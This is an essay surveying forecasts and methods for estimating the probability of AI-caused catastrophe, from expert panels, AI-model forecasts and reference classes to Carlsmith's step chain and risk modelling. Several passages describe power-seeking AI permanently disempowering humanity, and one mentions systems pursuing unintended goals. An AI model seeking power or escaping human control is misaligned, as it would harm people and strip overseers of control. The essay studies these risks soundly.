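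### A million deaths

LEAP's next estimate is for an AI-caused global catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2050. LEAP's published results have nothing between 50 deaths and about 830 million. Since the probability of reaching a death toll can't rise as the toll gets higher, the probability of an AI event that kills at least a million people by 2050 should be between 2% and 62%. The two LEAP figures therefore barely narrow down the probability of the harms that matter most to someone who fears a very large disaster but doesn't expect extinction.

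In a Delphi study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 272 experts from 37 countries answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 areas of AI risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", began at more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or an equivalent harm to society. Assuming that organisations and governments added no new safeguards against AI risks, they gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. The average was highest for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design (21.5%), followed by AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) and power centralisation (18.0%).

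LEAP's experts put the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 at 0.3%, about a seventieth of the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities. Most of the gap could come from how much harm each question required. Saeri and colleagues note that their definition was much more lenient than those of forecasting tournaments, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. LEAP's own answers suggest how much this can matter. Its experts gave a probability of about 15% for 50 deaths or $100 billion by 2031, roughly fifty times their figure for a global catastrophe by 2030.

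But the different thresholds can't explain the whole gap. Any single event that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would also pass LEAP's lower threshold. If the two panels agreed about the risks and counted the same kinds of event, the Delphi figures should be below about 15%. Three of them, each for a single area of risk, are 18% or higher.

Part of the explanation is that the Delphi study did not require a single event, or any deaths. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, an article about the study, includes a comment that a year's unemployment among graphic designers would count as financial damage, even if society gained overall. By that measure, if two million people each lost a year's pay of $50,000, the loss would be a $100 billion catastrophe. Falls in share prices raise the same problem. A reader of *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*,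 a comparison of forecasting questions, noted that the sudden popularity of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had moved technology shares by around $1 trillion, and asked whether that should count.

The forecasts also depend on the safeguards assumed. LEAP's forecasters could account for any safeguards they expected, while the Delphi study's headline figures assume no new ones. When the Delphi experts imagined "pragmatic", cost-effective measures, their probability for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and only five areas stayed above 10%. The study described these measures only vaguely, so each expert may have had different ones in mind.

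The choice of panel probably pushed the figures up as well. Its members specialised in AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and they rated only the areas they said they knew, so each area had between 34 and 163 raters. Someone who has spent years studying AI-enabled weapons is likely to be more worried about them than the average expert. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. They also report means, which a minority of very high answers can pull far above the median. The published comparison doesn't show how much each of these causes contributes to the remaining gap.

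The 24 probabilities also cannot be combined as if they were independent, because the areas overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the resulting pandemic could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 areas each had a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years, treating them as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9^18). Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring that the experts thought it was high.

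### A tenth of humanity

Two recent sets of forecasts, one from LEAP's experts and one from the AI models behind AIRO, give the probability that a tenth of the world's population will die over the same three horizons. All the figures are medians.

| AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
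| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO models, overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In LEAP's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the risk as roughly five times higher in the rapid scenario, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelve times higher. This makes sense if the danger comes from powerful AI, because a world with slow progress has little of it by 2030 but may have a great deal by 2100, which narrows the gap. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society and governments less time to adapt.

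Experts also attribute a larger share of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid. In that scenario, the median expert puts the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, against 10% for one caused by AI. The Institute calculated AI's share of the risk for each expert separately, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Experts disagreed partly because those who gave AI a large share found it hard to imagine a future catastrophe in which AI played no part, while others saw dangers that were independent of AI.

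We could calculate the overall figures by weighting each scenario by its probability, but LEAP's early results did not provide reliable probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) points out that the survey asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for events, and that the report then presented these percentages as the probabilities of the scenarios. The two can differ. A forecaster who is certain that progress will fall midway between two scenarios may expect the panel to split evenly between them, without thinking that either has a 50% chance of coming true. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised its report.

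The same critic complained that even the slow scenario assumed something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, though the Institute's description of a mere assistant sounds more modest. If the critic is right, the figures for slow progress apply to a world where AI still advances a good deal, and the risk could be lower if progress stalled.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects weekly forecasts from four models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. They were the highest-scoring eligible models on an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI, with one taken from each model family. According to AIRO, each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The figures in the table are from September 10, 2026.

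For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. Because the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, the other two forecasts must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5 was therefore close to the human experts and well below the other three models. A different choice of four models could easily have produced a different headline result.

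AIRO also gives a probability of 0.01% for the next 12 months. If the risk were the same every year, 0.47% by the end of 2030 would mean about 0.11% a year, eleven times as much, so the models' forecasts evidently imply that the risk will rise. Their forecasts for the longer horizons imply about 0.14% a year for the rest of the period to 2030, 0.29% a year from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% a year from 2051 to 2100. LEAP's medians imply a flatter path, with about 0.07% a year until 2030, 0.09% until 2050 and 0.06% after that. These yearly rates are approximate because they come from separate medians, but in both sets the average yearly risk is higher between 2031 and 2050 than it is at present.

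The models' forecasts for 2030 also depend on how fast AI improves in the next few months. Each model predicted the top score on Epoch AI's index six months ahead, then estimated the risk of catastrophe assuming a score it had given only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. The Forecasting Research Institute found that this assumption raised the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from 0.47% to nearly 0.7%, a factor of 1.42.

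AIRO is not an independent check on LEAP, because its models learned from text that people wrote about AI risk and could find published expert forecasts while researching their answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives some idea of how similar models' answers on this subject are. Kauk asked 241 models, without web access, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 10%, and nine tenths of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. They referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Because the models share so much training data, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among people who have thought about the question separately.

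Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher probabilities. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. This could mean that better models estimate the risk more accurately, or only that they have learned more from what worried people have written.

### Extinction

The questions in LEAP's Wave 9 went no further than the death of a tenth of humanity. For separate forecasts of catastrophe and extinction from AI, we have to go back to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists to debate risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and offered them money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median expert gave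 a 12% chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.4%.

The two groups' probabilities of catastrophe differed by a factor of nearly six, but they roughly agreed about how often a catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives 25% for the experts and about 19% for the superforecasters. So both groups' medians suggest that, if AI killed a tenth of humanity, there would be at least a three-in-four chance that some people survived. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 329 forecasters gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by 95% or more. This is compatible with the two groups' figures, since a 95% reduction is a slightly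 easier threshold to meet than extinction and should have a slightly higher probability.

Applying the tournament's ratios to LEAP's 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 would put extinction from AI at about 1%. This assumes that one panel's ratios hold for the other, which they would not if progress since 2022 had changed what forecasters think an AI catastrophe would look like. The estimate also does not cover whether survivors would recover.

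Some published accounts of the tournament give higher figures for AI. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, recalled 6% and 1% as the probabilities of extinction from AI. Those were the median probabilities of extinction from all causes, and the corresponding figures for catastrophe were 20% and 9%.

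The threshold of harm and the time horizon can greatly affect how much forecasters disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. When the horizon was 1,000 years and the outcomes also included AI halving the population and greatly reducing human wellbeing, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Rodriguez and Harris quote Karger's view that the groups mainly disagreed about timing. That is plausible, since both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the questions also differed in severity, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

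AI researchers' most quoted figure doesn't belong on the curve, because the question behind it had no time horizon and combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. A researcher could consistently give that combined outcome a higher probability than the death of a tenth of humanity. The figure comes from a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 1,321 researchers answered the question that Kauk later put to the models. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, so the median is a poor guide to any one researcher's view. Because the question was so different, the median doesn't show that these researchers agree with the LEAP group, whose figure was 5% by 2100.

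### How the forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, but the tournament also asked about nearer events. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

One result can't show that either group is badly calibrated, but this one counts somewhat in the experts' favour, because they gave it nearly four times the probability the superforecasters did. That doesn't mean the experts were also nearer the truth about extinction. A forecaster can underestimate how quickly machines will learn mathematics and still be right that people will keep them under control.

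The tournament's experts also may not have been typical. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that about 42% of them had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange possibilities seriously. Few people on either side changed their minds, so the debate did little to show which group was right.

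LEAP's experts may also have been too cautious about the pace of progress. Murphy and colleagues report that in the survey's first months, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published an AI-found solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on September 8, 2026, about a year after the experts had answered. The experts did think success more likely than not, but few people who expected it within a year would have given only a 60% chance by 2040.

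AI models now forecast short-range events about as well as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that one model reached parity with superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. These results are a good reason to take AIRO's 12-month figure seriously, but a weaker reason to trust its figures for 2050 and 2100, because skill at predicting next month's events may not carry over to predicting a catastrophe decades away.

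The errors about mathematics bear on the risk forecasts in one way, through the expected pace of AI progress. LEAP's experts think a catastrophe by 2050 is five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow, and their survey closed three months before the Navier–Stokes result. By the panel's figures, an expert who now thinks rapid progress is more likely than they did in June should raise their estimate from 2% towards 5%.

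## Estimating the probability of an event that has never happened

No AI system has killed a million people, so forecasters cannot estimate the probability of such a catastrophe by counting past ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a probability in only three ways: by counting similar past events (induction), by calculating from a theory of how the event comes about (deduction), or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement (subjective estimation). They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

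They accept in principle that a unique event can be given a probability, and they don't mind academics and companies making such forecasts. But they argue that a government must justify limiting people's freedom, for instance by stopping developers from releasing powerful models for anyone to download, and that a number with no method behind it is not a justification. If two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence before acting on it.

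Tokson (2024), a law professor, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification based on risks they can only estimate roughly. Tokson thinks that a ban on acting on beliefs that reasonable people can reject would invalidate much existing law. This is a good answer to the demand for precision, but we have to look at the methods to know whether the estimates for AI are any good. Narayanan and Kapoor were also writing mainly about extinction, and some of their objections are weaker for disasters that most people would survive.

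### Counting past cases

To estimate a probability by counting, you choose a reference class, meaning a set of past cases that resemble the one you care about, and work out how often the event happened. Car insurers do this with drivers of a similar age in the same city. If the event has never happened, its base rate is zero, which is a poor estimate for anything possible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way round this. Suppose you begin by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and then observe n trials in which the event does not happen. Your probability for the next trial should be

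1/(n + 2)

After ten trials, this is 1/12, or 8.3%.

The "rule of three" gives an upper bound on the probability of an event that has never happened. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n when n is large. After 100 trials without the event, any probability above 3% would mean that such a record had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The true probability could be anywhere below 3%, including zero.

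Both rules require someone to decide what counts as a trial. Suppose each trial is a year, and the event is AI killing a tenth of humanity. On Laplace's assumptions, after n years without such an event, the chance of at least one in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). The answer for the next ten years therefore depends almost entirely on when we start counting.

| Start of the count | Years without the event | Chance in the next ten years |
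|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 67% |
| Dartmouth workshop on AI, 1956 | 70 | 12% |
| Earliest *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | 0.003% |

The highest figure is about 20,000 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same fact, that the event has never happened. None of them is very convincing. Four years is hardly any evidence, so the first figure mostly reflects the assumption that every probability was equally plausible to begin with. The last figure counts hundreds of thousands of years before computers existed as years without an AI catastrophe.

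Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* is the most thorough attempt to find better classes. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) One class consists of past inventions that a reasonable observer might have feared would wipe out humanity, none of which did. Freitas-Groff uses a variant of Laplace's rule, 1/(2n + 2), which starts from a different assumption about which probabilities are plausible. Sorting the inventions into ten broad categories gives a 4.5% chance of extinction within ten years of a new threatening invention. Counting each invention separately gives 0.5%, which implies about 91 inventions. A third way of counting gives 5.9%. Laplace's own rule would roughly double each of these figures, so the starting assumption also matters, though less than how the inventions are counted.

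AI can also be classed as a newly arrived intelligent species. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans reached them, which suggests a probability of 50%. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and the others don't seem to have driven anything extinct. Averaging over all the great apes lowers the figure to about 6%, and averaging over the 450 or so primate species lowers it to 0.1%. Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff's estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

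Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the choice of past data determines any estimate of AI risk. A car insurer's estimates might vary by only 20% with that choice, which is good enough for setting premiums. They add that no amount of data on animal extinctions can show whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Tokson replies that the parts of the scenario have precedents, even if the whole does not. AI already beats people at many narrow tasks, existing systems have pursued goals their designers did not intend, and capable species have displaced less capable ones.

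Precedents like these make the story more plausible, but they don't establish a probability. Freitas-Groff claims only that reference classes give a starting point, which can then be adjusted. Most of them don't support a probability of doom above 50%, but many give figures too high to dismiss as fantasy. Anyone could widen the range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 by thinking of another class, so it shouldn't be read as a confidence interval.

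Counting past cases works better for disasters short of extinction, because some have happened. The Black Death may have killed more than a tenth of humanity in the fourteenth century, and the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions. These cases show how deadly a pandemic can be, which is relevant if AI helps someone start one, but they don't show how likely AI is to help. Freitas-Groff also used the reference classes to estimate the share of humanity's resources that AI might come to control, and got averages of 16% to 26%, far above the averages for extinction. This share isn't a probability of disaster, because people might willingly give AI control of a quarter of the economy and be happy with the result.

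### Extrapolating from smaller harms

Narayanan and Kapoor are willing to estimate the probability of one catastrophe without a recorded precedent, a giant asteroid impact. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts, and the frequency of impacts falls regularly with size, so they can extend the pattern to sizes nobody has seen. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests around the world.

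In principle, we could do the same with AI accidents. Many kinds of disaster have a heavy tail, a pattern in which the few largest events account for much of the total loss. The usual model is a power law. Among events that kill at least m people, the fraction that kill at least x is

(m/x)^α

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. An analyst chooses m and collects the k events that reached it. The standard estimate of α is k divided by the sum of ln(death toll/m) over those events. Multiplying the fraction by the number of events a year gives the yearly rate of events that kill at least x people.

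If 20 AI accidents in the past decade had each killed at least ten people, and fitting a power law to their death tolls gave an α of 0.75, the estimated fraction of such accidents that kill at least a million would be (10/1,000,000)^0.75, or about 0.018%. At two accidents a year, the rate of accidents that large would be about 0.036% a year. But an estimate of α from only 20 events has a standard error of about α/√20, or 0.17. The 95% range for α therefore runs from about 0.42 to 1.08, and the yearly rate from 1.6% down to 0.0008%. Sampling error alone makes the rate uncertain by a factor of about 2,000, even if the power law is exactly right.

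The real data were thinner than this. In a public database of AI incidents, Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen in which AI systems killed people, and probably fewer than ten on a reasonable count. The curves fitted to these incidents gave nonsensical results. The chance of AI killing eight billion people in a single year came out higher than the chance that all the AI companies since 1982 would do so. Freitas-Groff attributed this to a fluke of the fit and advised great scepticism about the whole exercise.

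Data from more accidents would narrow the range of estimates, but extrapolation would still assume that the largest events are bigger versions of the small ones. That is true of asteroids but probably not of AI, because a person killed by a self-driving car and a million people killed by an engineered virus would have almost nothing in common except the involvement of a computer. Even a complete record of the car accidents could lead us to overestimate the risk, by suggesting that such accidents can grow without limit when they can't, or to underestimate it, by leaving out a danger that appears only once AI systems can do something new. Extrapolation is more defensible where large and small events share a cause, as with cyberattacks that spread through widely used software.

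Asteroid risk is also simpler to estimate because, as a reader commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asteroids arrive whether or not anyone prepares. Astronomers can estimate the risk with no defences in place, then estimate how much a defence would reduce it. AI has no such baseline because it exists only if people build it, and companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions. The Delphi study asked its experts to assume no new safeguards, but it is hard to say what that world would look like.

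### Multiplying the steps

When there are no past catastrophes to count, a forecaster may still be able to break one into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply. The best-known example for AI is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks like scientific research or military strategy. The worry is that such systems would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. The catastrophe is divided into six steps that must all happen by 2070, and the probability of each is conditional on the steps before it.

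| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
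| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

People usually quote the last figure, about 5%. For disasters short of that, the more relevant figure is the 13.5% probability after the fourth step, which is harm above $1 trillion. Subtracting the 5.4% probability of also reaching the fifth step, lasting disempowerment, leaves about 8% for harm on that scale without disempowerment. On these numbers, if power-seeking AI does that much damage, there is a 60% chance that humanity keeps or regains control.

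The 8% is not a probability of mass death, because Carlsmith's threshold is set in 2021 dollars and covers the combined damage from any number of incidents. A series of thefts and blackouts that killed hardly anyone could reach it.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The effect on the 8% depends on which steps changed. If the probabilities of the first four steps rose enough to double the total, the 8% would double too. If only step five rose, from 40% to 80%, the 13.5% would not change, and the part without disempowerment would shrink from 8% to 2.7%. Someone's estimate of existential catastrophe can therefore rise while their estimate of lesser catastrophes falls.

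Tokson recommends the same method, saying that one need only multiply the estimated probabilities of the components. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the result is only as reliable as the theory behind it. Their example is Sherlock Holmes, who can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Nobody understands AI development this well, and each of Carlsmith's six numbers is a judgement. Raising them all by ten percentage points (and capping the last at 100%) gives an overall probability of 12.7%, while lowering them all by ten gives 1.6%. Carlsmith calls the estimate "highly-unstable" and hopes mainly to help people argue productively.

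The chain helps two people who disagree about the total find the step they disagree on and see which probabilities new evidence should change. After the advances of 2026, many people would put the first step well above 65%. At 95%, with the other steps unchanged, the probability of harm above $1 trillion rises from 13.5% to about 20%, and that of existential catastrophe from 5.1% to 7.5%.

A common objection is that the steps are not independent. Carlsmith's method allows for this, since each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, but people find it hard to think that way. Suppose a forecaster believes AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of six steps has a 90% probability if it is hard and 10% if it is easy. The average for every step is 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The right answer is about 27%, nearly all of it from the case in which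 AI is hard to control. If the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step should have a probability of 82%, and the later ones should be higher still.

Long chains can also understate a risk because people are reluctant to write 98% or 99%. Ten steps at a cautious 90% each come to only 35%, even if the forecaster would be astonished to see any of them fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, which is somewhat reassuring, though he chose both sets of numbers. People can also overstate a risk, because a detailed story often seems more likely than a vague one even though every added detail makes it less likely. Writing down the steps is a good defence against this.

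Carlsmith's chain also leaves out disasters that don't involve an AI system seeking power. Terrorists might use an obedient system to make a weapon, or a badly designed one might bring down an electrical grid. This omission matters more for large-scale catastrophe than for permanent disempowerment, because there are more ways to do a trillion dollars of damage than to take over the world. If the numbers in the chain are right, 13.5% is a minimum for the probability of harm on that scale from AI of any kind.

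### Modelling whole scenarios

Engineers have long used similar methods for accidents they had not yet seen. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a nuclear disaster into failures of pumps, valves and operators, gave each a probability and worked out which combinations would cause a catastrophe. The reactor designers knew what the parts were and how they could fail. AI developers know much less about their systems, but several groups are trying to adapt the approach. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues that the approach needs both scenarios and estimates. Estimates are needed to judge whether a precaution is worth taking. Researchers who work without scenarios tend to measure whatever is easiest, such as a model's test scores, and don't work out how harm could follow.

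A companion paper gives the fullest procedure so far. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed it on cyberattacks that use large language models:

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gave 560 possibilities, which the researchers cut down to a representative few.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage a successful attack does.
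3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using historical records where they exist.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, mainly benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could do tasks up to a given difficulty. Following a variant of the Delphi method, the experts give a best guess, a low value, a high value and their confidence that the truth lies in between.
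6. Run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges and calculates the yearly damage.

Suppose that 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year, and that each attack has a 50% chance of getting in, then a 40% chance of going unnoticed, then a 10% chance of disabling its target. Of the 200 attempts, 2% succeed, or four a year. If each successful attack costs $25 million, the annual cost is $100 million. If AI raises the attempts to six per group and the three chances to 60%, 50% and 20%, there are 18 successes a year and the cost rises to $450 million. The simulation repeats this calculation with many different values to produce a range of costs, with a probability for each part of the range.

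To test whether their expert reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, having secretly falsified three of them and the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and cybersecurity has plenty of real attacks to learn from. Loss of control has no baseline of past cases, so an expert would have less basis for noticing a false number.

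The method is weakest for the largest disasters. The experts' ranges express their uncertainty about averages, and the simulation leaves out random variation from year to year. If an attack causing $1 trillion of damage had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, it would add an average of $1 billion a year, but the simulation might never produce a $1 trillion loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge they probably underestimate the total risk when losses have a heavy tail, and they recommend modelling the tail separately. They also don't account for a link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, though easier attacks would surely attract more attackers.

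*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) gives a longer list of difficulties, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten quantities has 45, so most modellers assume that none are related. This is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Most models also describe a single moment, although real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Participants thought that many current methods in effect give only a lower bound on the risk, because no model covers every scenario, but this holds only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high.

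The hardest problem is checking the estimates. Flood modellers can compare their models with flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to help prevent any from happening. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial substitutes, such as testing how much the result changes with each input, or building several models on different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the expected damage but identify the same precaution as the most effective, which may be enough to make a decision. Some teams also use language models in place of scarce human experts, which is inexpensive but relies on AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems.

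### Storytellers and underwriters

All these methods start from a disaster that someone has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think the bigger problem is that the list of disasters is incomplete. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that, in their phrase, God alone knows. Analysts who learn only from the first group make the mistake Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record.

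Their remedy is to pair storytellers with insurance underwriters, who decide what a risk should cost to insure. An agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, including who did what and what could have prevented it. The underwriters, working separately, estimate its probability over a given period and the losses if it happens, and revise these estimates as real events occur. The agency combines the results into an updated estimate of the risk, publishes it with the story, and then starts on a new catastrophe. Each round adds a disaster to the imagined group.

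In the simplest model, catastrophes of a given type occur at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a loss Z of random size. The expected loss over t years is λ × t × the average of Z. If a type of attack happened once in 50 years on average and cost $50 billion each time, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year. Before adding up the expected losses from different types, underwriters must make sure that the types don't overlap.

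Probabilities are hard to estimate from very specific stories. *Dark Speculation* gives the example of a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a particular Tuesday. The probability of exactly that event is practically zero, so underwriters have to estimate the probability of the wider class of events it represents, and different people may define that class differently. The stories also can't show how much risk remains from disasters nobody has imagined. The procedure can still reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because a frightening story may look much less likely once someone has to price it.

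The car bomb comes from a yearly "data call" that the US Treasury has run since 2016 under its terrorism insurance programme, which Congress set up in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate what they would lose. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI. In the Treasury's 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. *TRIA has never paid a claim* (Recamara, 2026) reported that the modelled insured losses came to $14.6 billion, with 88% of them in a type of coverage that the programme's designers did not have in mind. The exercise revealed this exposure without a real attack.

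The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and it seems likely to continue. By late September 2026 both houses of Congress had approved seven-year extensions, although they still disagreed about some thresholds (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI catastrophe might be global and might set off others, so an exercise for AI could look quite different. They answer that many AI disasters would cause familiar kinds of damage, and that in late 2001 people thought terrorism was uninsurable too.

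The data call is seriously limited as a guide to probability because its scenario question covers only how much insurers would lose, not how likely the attack is. Calculating an expected loss requires both. *Dark Speculation* calls on underwriters to estimate the probability, where they have much less experience to draw on. And because the terrorism programme has never paid a claim, nobody has been able to compare even the loss estimates with a real attack that it covered.

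### Judgement and track records

Every one of these methods relies at some point on someone's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor describe subjective probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers", and they point out that in the 2022 forecasting tournament a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster gave estimates that differed by a factor of at least 100. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will be powerful are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about its risks are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low because they think those who want to restrict freedom should carry the burden of proof. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would increase it.

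Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when events are rare, we can't settle such disputes in the usual way, by checking how well people's past forecasts turned out. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, showing that the first was better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

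These numbers depend heavily on how the test is set up. Under the first rule, about a thousand questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones and the events' true probabilities were spread evenly below 1%. A suitable test could therefore show that a forecaster generally exaggerates small risks, but it would not show who was right about AI, because skill on the test questions may not carry over.

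Waiting to see what happens is no quicker. Suppose one person thinks the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe is 1%, and another thinks it is 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe is slightly more likely if the second is right, by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. For the evidence to favour the second person by 10 to 1, we need

(0.999/0.99)^n = 10

which gives n = 254 years. Long before then, AI would have changed so much that neither figure still applied. A single catastrophe, on the other hand, would favour the first person by 10 to 1 at once. For more frequent events the wait is shorter. It takes about 24 quiet years to distinguish 10% a year from 1%, so we can learn something within a lifetime about forecasts of smaller AI disasters.

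### Failed forecasts of doom

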